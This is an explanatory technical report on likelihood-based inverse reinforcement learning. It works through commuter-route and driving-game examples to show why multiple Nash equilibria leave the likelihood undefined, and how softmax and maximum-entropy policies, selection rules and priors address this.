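# Why likelihood-based inverse reinforcement learning needs a unique equilibrium, and how maximum-entropy formulations handle the problem

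## What are demonstrations, rewards and equilibria?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from recorded behaviour, a reward function that would account for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, which is a number for each thing an agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the IRL problem for a single agent and named two uses for it: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

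Researchers usually infer rewards from demonstrations because hand-written rewards can produce unintended behaviour. If a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded each time it picks up dirt, it gets the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that hand-tuning rewards gets harder with every agent added, because the agents may have entirely different goals.

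Inference also changes when there are several agents. Whether a driver on a narrow road should keep left depends on what the oncoming driver does, so an observer cannot judge one driver's choice without assuming something about the other's. Game theory therefore replaces the idea of optimal behaviour with that of an equilibrium. But a game may have several equilibria, and a method that scores each candidate reward by its likelihood (how probable that reward makes the recorded behaviour) must then specify which equilibrium the players were following.

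### One agent

The standard model of a single agent's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

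A policy π(a | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy averages this over all the chance in the policy and the environment:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

In IRL the reward is the unknown, so the observer gives it adjustable parameters θ. The most common choice is a weighted sum of features:

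r(s, a; θ) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The features φ are things an observer can measure, and the weights θ are what the observer wants to learn. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2018) gives the example of drivers choosing routes. An observer can easily record travel time, distance and the number of intersections, but can't directly see how much each driver minds them. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) notes that the linear form can represent any reward in a finite one-shot game if each combination of actions has its own feature. This requires one parameter per combination, which may be a great many to estimate.

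A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T). The environment draws a starting state, the demonstrator's policy draws an action, the environment draws the next state, and so on. The demonstration set D = {τ₁, …, τ_M} contains M such sequences. In the setting of Yu and colleagues, the learner has only D and cannot ask the demonstrators what they would have done in other states.

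### Several agents

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with N players instead of one. In state s, each player i picks an action aᵢ, the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) determines the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a), which may depend on everyone's actions. The subscript −i stands for all players except i, so the joint policy (πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) consists of player i's policy and the other players' policies, and Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is player i's expected return under it.

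Once the other players have settled on their policies, player i faces an ordinary one-agent problem. A solution to that problem is a best response. Formally, πᵢ is a best response to π₋ᵢ if

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every alternative policy πᵢ′.

The inequality above means that player i cannot do better, given the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen policies in which the inequality holds for every player, so each policy is a best response to the others and no player gains by deviating alone. For Markov games, *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) requires this from every state, not only on average over the starting states. Every finite one-shot game has at least one Nash equilibrium, a standard result stated in Farina's MIT lecture notes, *Setting and equilibria*. The result does not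 limit how many equilibria a game can have.

Regret measures how far a joint policy falls short of this:

Regᵢ(π) = max over πᵢ′ of Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Player i's regret is the most that player could gain by switching policy while the others kept theirs. A set of independent policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero. Recent work on multi-agent imitation learning often uses the largest regret among the players, called the Nash gap, as its measure. A pair of policies with a Nash gap of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues describe this practice but choose a different measure for their own setting, because regret does not account for how the other players would react to a change of policy.

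Independence is a real restriction, and a correlated equilibrium drops it. Let μ be a probability distribution over joint actions in a one-shot game. It is a correlated equilibrium if

Σₐ μ(a) rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σₐ μ(a) rᵢ(f(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every rule f from i's actions to i's actions.

The rule f is a plan for disobedience, such as "when told Left, go Right". Farina's way of reading the formula is to imagine a trusted mediator who draws a joint action from μ and tells each player only its own part. The mediator can recommend but cannot enforce, and μ is an equilibrium if nobody has a reason to disobey. Waugh and colleagues offer a traffic light as the everyday case. They add that players need no such device if they meet repeatedly, since some simple learning rules, which each player follows separately, lead to correlated play in the long run. Every Nash equilibrium is also a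 correlated equilibrium, namely one in which the mediator draws each player's part independently. (In a Markov game, expected return takes the place of the one-shot reward.)

The last definition is of a different kind. The Shannon entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x)

and it measures how unpredictable a draw from p is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms a fair coin has entropy 0.693. Entropy has nothing to do with whether behaviour is rational. It matters for IRL because an observer can use it to choose among behaviours that the evidence leaves open.

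### The driving game

Two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each must choose Left or Right without consulting the other. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, use this as their example of a pure coordination game, with a payoff of 1 to both drivers if they pick the same side and 0 if they do not. Put an unknown θ in place of the 1 and it becomes a small IRL problem:

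| | Driver 2: Left | Driver 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Left** | θ, θ | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1: Right** | 0, 0 | θ, θ |

The game has one state and one move, so a demonstration is a pair of sides, such as (Left, Left). A negative θ describes drivers who would rather collide. This is odd on a road, but an observer who does not know θ cannot rule it out beforehand.

To find the Nash equilibria, let p be the probability that driver 1 goes Left and q the probability that driver 2 does. Driver 1 expects θq from Left and θ(1 − q) from Right. The advantage of Left is therefore

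θq − θ(1 − q) = θ(2q − 1)

and for driver 2, by the same reasoning, it is θ(2p − 1).

When θ > 0, there are three Nash equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin. If q > ½, Left is strictly better for driver 1, so p = 1. Left is then strictly better for driver 2 as well, so q = 1 and both keep left. If q < ½, the same steps lead to both keeping right. If q = ½, driver 1 is indifferent between the sides. Driver 2 is mixing, so it must be indifferent too, since otherwise it would always choose the better side. Its indifference requires 2p − 1 = 0, so p = ½.

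For θ below 0, the payoffs change sign. If q is more than one half, driver 1 prefers Right, which makes driver 2 strictly prefer Left, and the equilibrium is (Right, Left). If q is less than one half, the equilibrium is (Left, Right). The coin-tossing equilibrium stays the same because indifference does not depend on the sign of θ. At θ = 0 every payoff is 0, so neither driver can gain by switching and every joint policy is an equilibrium.

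For positive θ, drivers receive θ each in the two equilibria where they always match, but only θ/2 each in the equilibrium where both toss coins, since they then match half the time. The coin-tossing equilibrium is also more fragile, because if driver 2 goes Left even 51% of the time, driver 1's only best response is to always go Left. Away from equilibrium, regret measures how much more a driver could have received by switching to a best response. Suppose θ = 1, driver 1 always goes Left and driver 2 goes Left with probability 0.3. Both drivers receive 0.3. Driver 1 would have received 0.7 by always going Right, a regret of 0.4, and driver 2 would have received 1 by always going Left, a regret of 0.7. The Nash gap is the larger of the two regrets, 0.7.

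A traffic light allows joint behavior that independent drivers cannot produce. Suppose it flashes "both Left" or "both Right" with equal probability. A driver told Left knows that the other was told Left too, and for positive θ has no reason to disobey. The drivers always match, yet each is on the left only half the time. By the definition above, for θ above 0, a distribution over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium exactly when each matched outcome is at least as probable as each mismatched one. Infinitely many distributions satisfy this condition, and their entropies range from 0 for both Left, through 0.693 for the traffic light, to 1.386 for two independent coin tosses.

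Real drivers do settle on a side. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, doubts that the law fully explains why British drivers keep left, since the same drivers often break other traffic laws. Nothing in θ explains it either, because payoffs that reward matching are the same in Britain and France.

### Two ambiguities

Here are the results in one table. "Yes" means that the behaviour is a Nash equilibrium for that range of θ.

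| | Both Left | Both Right | One Left, one Right | Each half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **θ > 0** | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **θ = 0** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **θ < 0** | no | no | yes | yes |

The rows show that one reward can allow several behaviours, and the columns show that one behaviour can fit several rewards. Yu and colleagues cite both difficulties in a single sentence to explain why IRL is ill-defined, and the two are easy to confuse.

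The ambiguity along the rows also exists for a single agent whenever two policies tie for best, but there it is mild because tied policies have the same expected return. In games, as Freihaut and Ramponi stress, different Nash equilibria can have different values. Policies from different equilibria may also fail to form an equilibrium together. If driver 1 follows the both-Left equilibrium while driver 2 follows the both-Right one, they crash. Farina shows that in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other. Outside that class, an observer needs a selection rule, meaning an assumption about which equilibrium the players follow, or with what probability they follow each. The concept of Nash equilibrium does not supply one. Bergerson's (2021) review of the field, *Multi-Agent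 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists as a practical limitation of the concept that it may leave several outcomes of equal value and no mechanism for choosing between them. Both Left and both Right are an example of such outcomes.

The older complaint about IRL is the ambiguity down the columns, where many rewards fit the same behaviour. Drivers who both keep left are in equilibrium for θ = 1, for θ = 100 and for θ = 0. The zero reward is the extreme case, because it makes any behaviour look rational, in games as well as for single agents. More data does not help, since even perfect information about optimal behaviour fails to identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note. The ambiguity is worse in the last column of the table, where an observer who knew for certain that both drivers toss fair coins, and who assumed only that they were in a Nash equilibrium, would not learn even the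 sign of θ. One response is to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit, as *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) does for two-player games.

Resolving one ambiguity does not resolve the other. An observer who knows that θ = 1 has nothing left to learn about the reward, but still cannot predict which side the next two drivers will take. If the observer instead knows that drivers with a positive θ always coordinate on Left, every positive θ gives the same definite prediction, so a record of drivers keeping left cannot distinguish θ = 1 from θ = 100.

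The rest of this report focuses mainly on the first ambiguity, in which one reward is consistent with several behaviours. A likelihood gives the probability of the observed behaviour under a candidate reward, so inference requires each candidate reward to determine a single probability distribution over behaviour.

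## How does maximum likelihood learn a reward from one agent's behaviour?

Maximum likelihood picks the reward parameters θ under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. For one agent, the probability of a demonstration τ has one factor for each draw in the process that produced it:

P(τ | θ) = P(s₁) × Πₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The environment contributes the starting-state probability and the transition probabilities. The agent contributes π_θ, the policy that an agent with reward θ would follow. If the demonstrations in D are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

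log L(θ) = Σ log P(s₁) + Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where each sum runs over all the demonstrations. Neither environment term contains θ. Both add the same amount to every candidate's score, so the observer can drop them and compare candidates by Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) alone.

The first term has to stay if demonstrators choose where to start based on their reward, because the starting states then carry information about θ. The observer usually still needs the transition probabilities to work out π_θ, because an action's value depends on which states it leads to.

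The remaining terms are a sum of log action probabilities. To compute it, the observer needs a function that maps each reward to exactly one policy.

### Why "an optimal policy" is not enough

The obvious choice for π_θ is an optimal policy. Suppose a driver can commute by route A or route B, and an observer records ten trips, seven by A and three by B. There is one state and one decision, so only the difference in reward matters, Δ = r_A − r_B.

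If Δ is positive, an optimal driver always takes A, so the recorded trips have likelihood 1⁷ × 0³ = 0. Even one trip by B would make the likelihood zero. If Δ is negative, the likelihood is 0⁷ × 1³ = 0. Only Δ = 0 can give the trips a nonzero likelihood, although a driver who takes A on 70% of trips presumably does not find the routes equally good.

Even Δ = 0 has no definite likelihood. When the routes tie, every mixture of them is optimal. If the driver takes A with probability p, the likelihood of the recorded sequence is

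p⁷(1 − p)³

which is about 0.00098 at p = ½, about 0.0022 at p = 0.7, and 0 at p = 1. One reward can therefore have any likelihood between 0 and 0.0022, depending on a choice of p that the reward does not settle.

Such ties are harmless when only the return matters, but the likelihood depends on the action probabilities, and two policies with the same return can assign very different probabilities to the same data.

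### Boltzmann policies

The usual repair is to assume that the agent chooses better actions more often, but not always. A Boltzmann policy, also called a softmax policy, has the form

π(a | s) = exp(λQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(λQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a), the action value, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and continuing to act from there. The rationality parameter λ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to value. At λ = 0 the agent picks actions at random, and as λ grows the policy approaches an optimal one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), derives exponential probabilities like these from the principle of maximum entropy, but many authors just assume them.

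For the two routes, the probability of A becomes p = 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)). Each Δ now gives one value of p, strictly between 0 and 1, and a tie gives exactly one half. The log-likelihood is 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to Δ is

λ(7 − 10p)

This slope is λ times the difference between the observed number of A trips and the expected number under the model. At Δ = 0 the expected number is five, so the slope is positive and increasing Δ raises the likelihood. The slope reaches zero at p = 0.7, where λΔ = ln(7/3). The data determine only the product λΔ, so the estimate of Δ is about 0.85 if λ = 1 and about 0.42 if λ = 2. If the driver had taken A all ten times, the likelihood would keep increasing with Δ and there would be no finite estimate.

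Learning a reward is easier when the agent makes only one decision. When actions have later consequences, Q(s, a) depends on how the agent will behave afterwards, so the observer has to decide whether to assume the agent anticipates its own future mistakes.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it does not. Their model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ\*(s, a)), where α plays the role of λ and Q\* is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally. Ties can make several policies optimal for the same reward, but these policies all have the same values, so Q\* and the softmax built on it are unique.

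They then combine this likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution representing the observer's earlier beliefs about the reward. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution, or posterior, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Suppose the observer of the two routes initially thought Δ = 0.85 and Δ = −0.85 equally plausible, with λ = 1. The seven A trips and three B trips favour the positive value by (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so its posterior probability is 97%. A prior can also keep the estimate finite when all ten trips use A, by making enormous rewards improbable.

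With many states the posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it using a random walk over a grid of reward vectors. At each proposed step, the algorithm checks whether the current policy is still optimal, updates it if not, and accepts the new reward with a probability that depends on the ratio of posterior probabilities. They prove that with a uniform prior the walk needs on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps for N states and error ε, provided that the rewards are no larger than order 1/N. This condition weakens the guarantee, because for a fixed α such small rewards describe an agent that behaves almost at random. Ramachandran and Amir regard the condition as harmless because rescaling rewards does not change the optimal policy, but rescaling does change a softmax likelihood, as the two routes show.

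In experiments on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, the method still recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less return. It did so even though neither simulated demonstrator was a Boltzmann agent. One had stopped learning before reaching an optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Likelihood without a prior

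Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, drop the prior and look for the single reward with the highest likelihood. They call the method maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. Their agent does count on its own future mistakes, since the value of the next state is an average of its action values, weighted by the softmax probabilities:

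V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The algorithm starts from random reward weights, computes Q and π, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises Σ log π_θ(a | s). For each recorded action, that direction is

∇ log π(a | s) = λ[∇Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) ∇Q(s, b)]

so a step raises the value of the recorded action relative to the average value of the actions available. The algorithm then recomputes Q and π and repeats.

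A small example in the paper shows why the comparison with other actions matters. An agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to a goal by one of the many shortest paths, and its path misses every puddle. A reward only for reaching the goal would make this path optimal, but it would make the shortest paths through puddles equally good, so the recorded path would share its probability with them. Penalising puddles makes the recorded path more likely, and the method gave puddles a lower reward than bare ground. With only one path, this is a guess, because the agent may have missed the puddles by chance.

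In a larger test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven methods on a 16 × 16 grid where each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Their method earned the most reward when given 30 or more demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse, which they attributed to the short demonstrations, and it improved with longer ones in a driving simulator. The demonstrator was again optimal rather than noisy, so the test did not satisfy the softmax assumption.

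The softmax probabilities depend on the values, and the values depend on the probabilities because these are used to average future values. A solution is therefore a set of values that the calculation returns unchanged. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether the calculation converges over an infinite horizon; they stopped after 100 rounds, which always gives a definite answer. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, later found a decision process with two states and two actions that has two solutions at some settings of λ. The same agent with the same reward then has two possible softmax policies, each giving its demonstrations a different likelihood. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds hides this, because the starting values determine which solution the calculation approaches.

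The reason is that a Boltzmann average can change by more than any of the action values do, while a maximum cannot. If every action value changes by at most 0.01, the maximum also changes by at most 0.01. Discounting then shrinks the difference between any two sets of starting values at every round, so both must converge to the same values. With a Boltzmann average, raising the better action's value also shifts probability towards that action. If two actions differ in value by 2 and λ = 1, raising the better one by 0.01 raises the average by about 0.011. The discount factor of 0.98 in Asadi and Littman's example is too close to 1 to bring that change back below 0.01.

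"An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning" proposes averaging action values with log[(1/n) Σₐ exp(ωQ(s, a))]/ω, where n is the number of actions. This average never magnifies differences between value estimates, so the Bellman equation that uses it has one solution. Apart from a constant, the same expression appears in entropy-regularised decision processes, where the agent receives a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. The best policy in these processes is also a softmax, called the soft-optimal policy, and each reward has exactly one. Recent work on maximum-likelihood IRL mostly uses this policy.

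### How much computation and data the method needs

A direct implementation is slow because every change to the reward requires solving the whole decision problem again. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* by alternating one step of policy improvement with one step of reward adjustment. The reward step uses a gradient much like the one for the two routes, which for a linear reward is the demonstrator's expected discounted feature totals minus those of the current soft-optimal policy.

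The policy can fall behind the reward it is supposed to fit. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the reward steps are small enough, the policy keeps up and the average squared gradient after K rounds is of order 1/√K. In general, this guarantees only a point where the likelihood is flat. If the reward is linear, the expected log-likelihood is concave, so any flat point is a global maximum.

They also tested whether a learned reward is useful for training a different agent. They learned a reward from a single demonstration by a simulated four-legged robot, then used it to train a disabled version of the robot. The disabled robot scored 188, compared with 156 with the best competing method and 320 when trained on the true reward, so the learned reward transferred, but with a large loss in performance.

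Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly the reward estimate improves with more demonstrations. They use a close relative of maximum likelihood that chooses the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable entropy-regularised return. The two methods give the same answer if transitions are deterministic. For linear rewards whose parameters the behaviour can identify, they prove that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. In the deterministic case, with a correct model, they also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. For the two routes at λ = 1, ten trips leave a standard error of about 0.69 on the estimate of 0.85, so the observer can barely tell which route the driver prefers. A thousand trips would reduce the standard error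 to about 0.07.

When transitions are random, a demonstrator may be lucky in where its actions lead, and this luck averages out only over infinitely many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that on a finite sample, it makes the two methods give different results and can make the likelihood non-concave, even for linear rewards. This doesn't contradict the result of Zeng and colleagues, which concerns the likelihood averaged over everything the demonstrator might do. No one yet knows whether an algorithm working from a finite sample with random transitions can be both fast and as accurate as the data allow.

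### Methods that need no likelihood

An observer can also learn a reward without assigning any probability to behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the founding paper by Ng and Russell, first describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For a driver who always takes A, these are all the rewards with Δ ≥ 0. The algorithms then have to choose among them. One way is to favour rewards that make the demonstrated policy beat the next best by a wide margin. Another, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is to favour small rewards that are zero in most states.

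*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) builds a learning method around such a margin. The method looks for costs under which an optimal policy mimics the expert. A follow-up paper, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2006), states that the example must have a lower cost than any other policy "with a loss-scaled margin", so policies very unlike the example must have a much higher cost, while similar ones need only a slightly higher cost.

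Ties cause no problem for these methods, because the observer only compares the demonstrated behaviour with the alternatives and never has to predict one policy. But the methods make little use of how often each route is taken. Suppose the required margin between the routes is 1 and each trip incurs a penalty equal to the amount by which it misses that margin. Ignoring any preference for small rewards, the total penalty is lowest at Δ = 1 whether the agent makes seven A trips and three B trips or nine and one. The Boltzmann estimate would rise from 0.85 in the first case to 2.2 in the second.

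Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward in the Bayesian model, given a prior concentrated around zero.

### People do not only err at random

A Boltzmann policy always gives the best action the highest probability, but human mistakes often do not fit this pattern. Bergerson concludes that random noise alone does not adequately model human behaviour, because biases push choices in a consistent direction and so distort the rewards an observer infers.

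In the two-route example, a wrong model of the driver can make maximum likelihood favour the worse route. Suppose route A saves the driver time worth 2 but carries a toll worth 2.3, billed at the end of the month, and the driver gives delayed costs half their proper weight. A then looks better by 2 − 1.15 = 0.85, and at λ = 1 the driver takes it on 70% of trips. With the toll counted in full, A is worse by 0.3. Maximum likelihood with a Boltzmann policy estimates Δ as 0.85, and more trips only make the observer more confident in that estimate. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the error, because some value of Δ reproduces any frequency of A strictly between 0 and 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's error bounds still hold when the model is wrong, but they then guarantee convergence to the reward whose predictions come closest to the behaviour, which need not be the driver's own.

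This is a serious objection to the Boltzmann policy, but not to likelihood itself. An observer can add the bias to the model as another parameter, provided that each combination of reward and bias still produces one policy. Bergerson describes single-agent studies that did this, inferring short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting (an exaggerated preference for the immediate) along with what the person wanted. But reward and bias can be difficult to tell apart. An unbiased driver with Δ = 0.85 and a biased one with Δ = −0.3 behave identically on this commute, so no number of trips will distinguish them. Moving the toll to a barrier on the road would reveal the difference, if both drivers give immediate costs their full weight. The unbiased driver would still take A on 70% of trips, and the biased one on about 43%.

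## Why does a game with several equilibria have no single likelihood?

A Boltzmann policy with unique action values gives a single agent one set of action probabilities for each reward, and therefore one likelihood. In a game, the assumption that the players are in a Nash equilibrium doesn't achieve this. The argument has four premises:

1. A likelihood assigns one number to each candidate θ, namely the probability of the demonstrations D if θ is the true reward.
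2. That probability depends on the joint policy π that the players follow.
3. The equilibrium assumption requires only that π belong to E(θ), the set of Nash equilibria of the game with reward θ.
4. Two members of E(θ) can give D different probabilities.

So θ alone does not determine the probability of D. An observer who wants a single number can study only games in which E(θ) has one member, or can add a selection rule w(π | θ), the probability that players with reward θ follow equilibrium π. With a finite number of equilibria, the likelihood is then

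L(θ) = Σ w(π | θ) P(D | π), summed over the equilibria π in E(θ).

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to infer firms' profits from the firms' decisions. In *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, Tamer (2003) calls a model incomplete if it allows more than one outcome for some values of its inputs without specifying which will occur.

Ties between optimal actions cause a similar but much smaller problem for a single agent. The commuter with two routes lacked a definite likelihood only at Δ = 0, and even the slightest change in the reward would break the tie. The driving game has several equilibria at every value of θ, and small changes to its payoffs would still leave more than one. If each driver received a bonus of 0.1θ when both kept left, keeping right would still be an equilibrium for positive θ, since a driver who switched sides alone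 would crash.

### Ten drivers' meetings

Suppose an observer records ten meetings in the driving game, all of them (Left, Left), and assumes that the drivers followed the same equilibrium throughout. For any positive θ the record has three possible probabilities:

- 1, if both drivers always keep left
- 0, if both always keep right
- (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, if each tosses a fair coin at every meeting

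When θ is negative, the record has probability 0 under the two equilibria in which the drivers always mismatch, and again has probability (1/4)¹⁰ under coin-tossing. The observer cannot tell which sign of θ makes the record more probable without specifying how the drivers would behave under each sign.

The table shows four selection rules applied to the same ten meetings.

| If θ > 0, drivers follow | If θ < 0, drivers follow | L(θ) for θ > 0 | L(θ) for θ < 0 | Sign favoured |
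|---|---|---|---|---|
| both Left | coin tosses | 1 | (1/4)¹⁰ | positive |
| coin tosses | coin tosses | (1/4)¹⁰ | (1/4)¹⁰ | neither |
| both Right | coin tosses | 0 | (1/4)¹⁰ | negative |
| one of the three equilibria, equally likely | one of the three equilibria, equally likely | about 1/3 | (1/3)(1/4)¹⁰ | positive |

If the rule always selects coin-tossing, every record has the same likelihood under positive and negative θ, so no amount of data can reveal the sign of θ. The rule that sends drivers with positive θ to the right is worse, because it leads the observer to conclude that the drivers prefer to crash even though they met ten times without crashing.

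None of these rules gives any information about the size of θ. Suppose instead that, for positive θ, both drivers keep left with probability θ/(1 + θ) and both keep right otherwise. The ten meetings would then favour large rewards over small ones, but only because of the rule.

A selection rule also has to specify how often the players choose an equilibrium. In the last row of the table they choose once and play that equilibrium at all ten meetings, which suits a country with a settled convention. Strangers meeting on unconnected roads are better modelled as choosing afresh at each meeting. For positive θ, (Left, Left) then has probability 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 at each meeting, and the likelihood falls from about 1/3 to (5/12)¹⁰, or about 0.00016.

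### Is uniqueness necessary?

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that much of the research on inferring rewards in games has concentrated on settings with a unique equilibrium. Their own method, which learns each player's reward separately, does not need one. A unique equilibrium does remove the ambiguity in the likelihood, provided the game has one under every candidate reward. Uniqueness under the players' true reward isn't enough, because the observer also has to compute likelihoods for the false candidates.

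But a likelihood does not require a unique equilibrium. The argument's fourth premise is false whenever all the equilibria for a given θ assign the same probability to what the observer records. Suppose the observer learns only whether the two drivers crashed, and rules out coin-tossing. Both remaining equilibria then give "no crash" probability 1 if θ is positive and probability 0 if θ is negative. So the likelihood is a definite number at every θ other than zero, even though the game still has two equilibria there.

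Even a unique equilibrium may not give a useful likelihood. If the equilibrium has no randomness, one mistake by one player gives the whole record a probability of zero, just as a single trip by the worse route did in the example of the optimal commuter.

### Choosing the equilibrium that fits best

The observer might also let the data choose. For each θ, find the equilibrium under which the record is most probable and use that probability as the score:

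L\*(θ) = max P(D | π) over the equilibria π in E(θ)

*Estimation and Identification of Structural Parameters in the Presence of Multiple Equilibria* (Cooper, 2002) mentions work by Bisin and Topa that puts all the weight on the most likely equilibrium in this way. The method always yields a number, and it does well on the ten meetings, where every positive θ scores 1 and every negative θ scores one in a million.

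The problem is that θ = 0 also scores 1, because every joint policy is an equilibrium there and the maximum runs over all of them. No other reward can score higher than θ = 0, whatever the data, and it can easily score lower. Suppose six of the ten meetings had been (Left, Left) and four (Right, Right). Neither convention allows both outcomes, so the best equilibrium for positive θ is for each driver to toss a coin, which scores 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. At θ = 0 the observer can pick a joint policy in which each driver independently goes left 60% of the time, which scores 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The highest-scoring reward is therefore the one that makes drivers indifferent to crashing, even though no one crashed in ten meetings.

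Ruling out θ = 0 would be enough here, since only the sign of θ would be left to determine, but it wouldn't be enough with more parameters. If each driver's reward depended only on what the *other* driver did, neither could gain by changing sides, so every joint policy would again be an equilibrium even though the rewards were not zero.

The underlying problem is that L\* isn't a probability. For positive θ, it gives a score of 1 to a record of ten meetings on the left and also to a record of ten meetings on the right, but the probabilities of two different records can't add up to more than 1. *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) notes the same defect in models of market entry, where a likelihood that ignores the multiplicity sums to more than 1. L\* credits a reward that allows many equilibria for each record it could explain, without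 lowering the score because its predictions are spread over all of them.

The problem gets worse if the equilibrium can vary from meeting to meeting, because all 1,024 sequences of ten matched pairs would then score 1 for every positive θ.

### Zero-sum games

Action probabilities can differ between equilibria even in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria give each player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game.

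In one zero-sum game, player 2 pays player 1 nothing after choosing Left. After choosing Right, player 2 pays 1 if player 1 chose Up and 2 if player 1 chose Down. Player 2 will always choose Left, so the game's value is 0 and player 1 gets the same payoff from Up and Down. If player 1 chooses Up with probability p, every p from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium, so the likelihood of ten recorded Ups, p¹⁰, can be anything from 0 to 1. Ties like this usually disappear when the payoffs change slightly, so the zero-sum case is more like the commuter's case than the driving game.

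Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, built a Bayesian method on this case. They assume that the observer knows the players' complete joint policy, not just a sample of their actions, and that the players follow a minimax policy, in which each player secures the best payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. In a zero-sum game, such a policy is a Nash equilibrium. If a reward has only one minimax policy, the likelihood is 1 when that is the observed policy and 0 otherwise. If a reward has several, Lin and colleagues first suppose that the players pick one uniformly at random, so each policy has likelihood 1/K, where K is a normalising constant.

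Lin and colleagues incorrectly describe the tied policies as countable. Any mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal, so two tied strategies produce a continuum of optimal ones, and a uniform choice from a continuum gives each policy probability zero. The observer could use probability densities instead, but a density under one reward is not comparable with the probability of 1 that another reward gives to its only optimal policy. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every reward of interest has a unique minimax policy.

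With a likelihood of only 1 or 0, the data can eliminate rewards but cannot rank those that remain. The prior has to do that. Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, and their estimate is the reward vector r that minimises

½(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to a set of linear inequalities stating that the observed policy is minimax for r. Here μ is the prior mean and Σ the prior covariance, which describes how beliefs about different rewards hang together. Both the objective and the constraints are convex, so a standard quadratic programme finds the answer.

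However, the inequalities do not enforce the uniqueness that the method assumes. They hold for any reward that has the observed policy as *one* of its minimax policies, and the zero reward always qualifies. With a prior centred on zero, the method would therefore return the zero reward whatever the players did. In practice, the method scores rewards by their best-fitting equilibrium and relies on the prior to avoid the zero reward.

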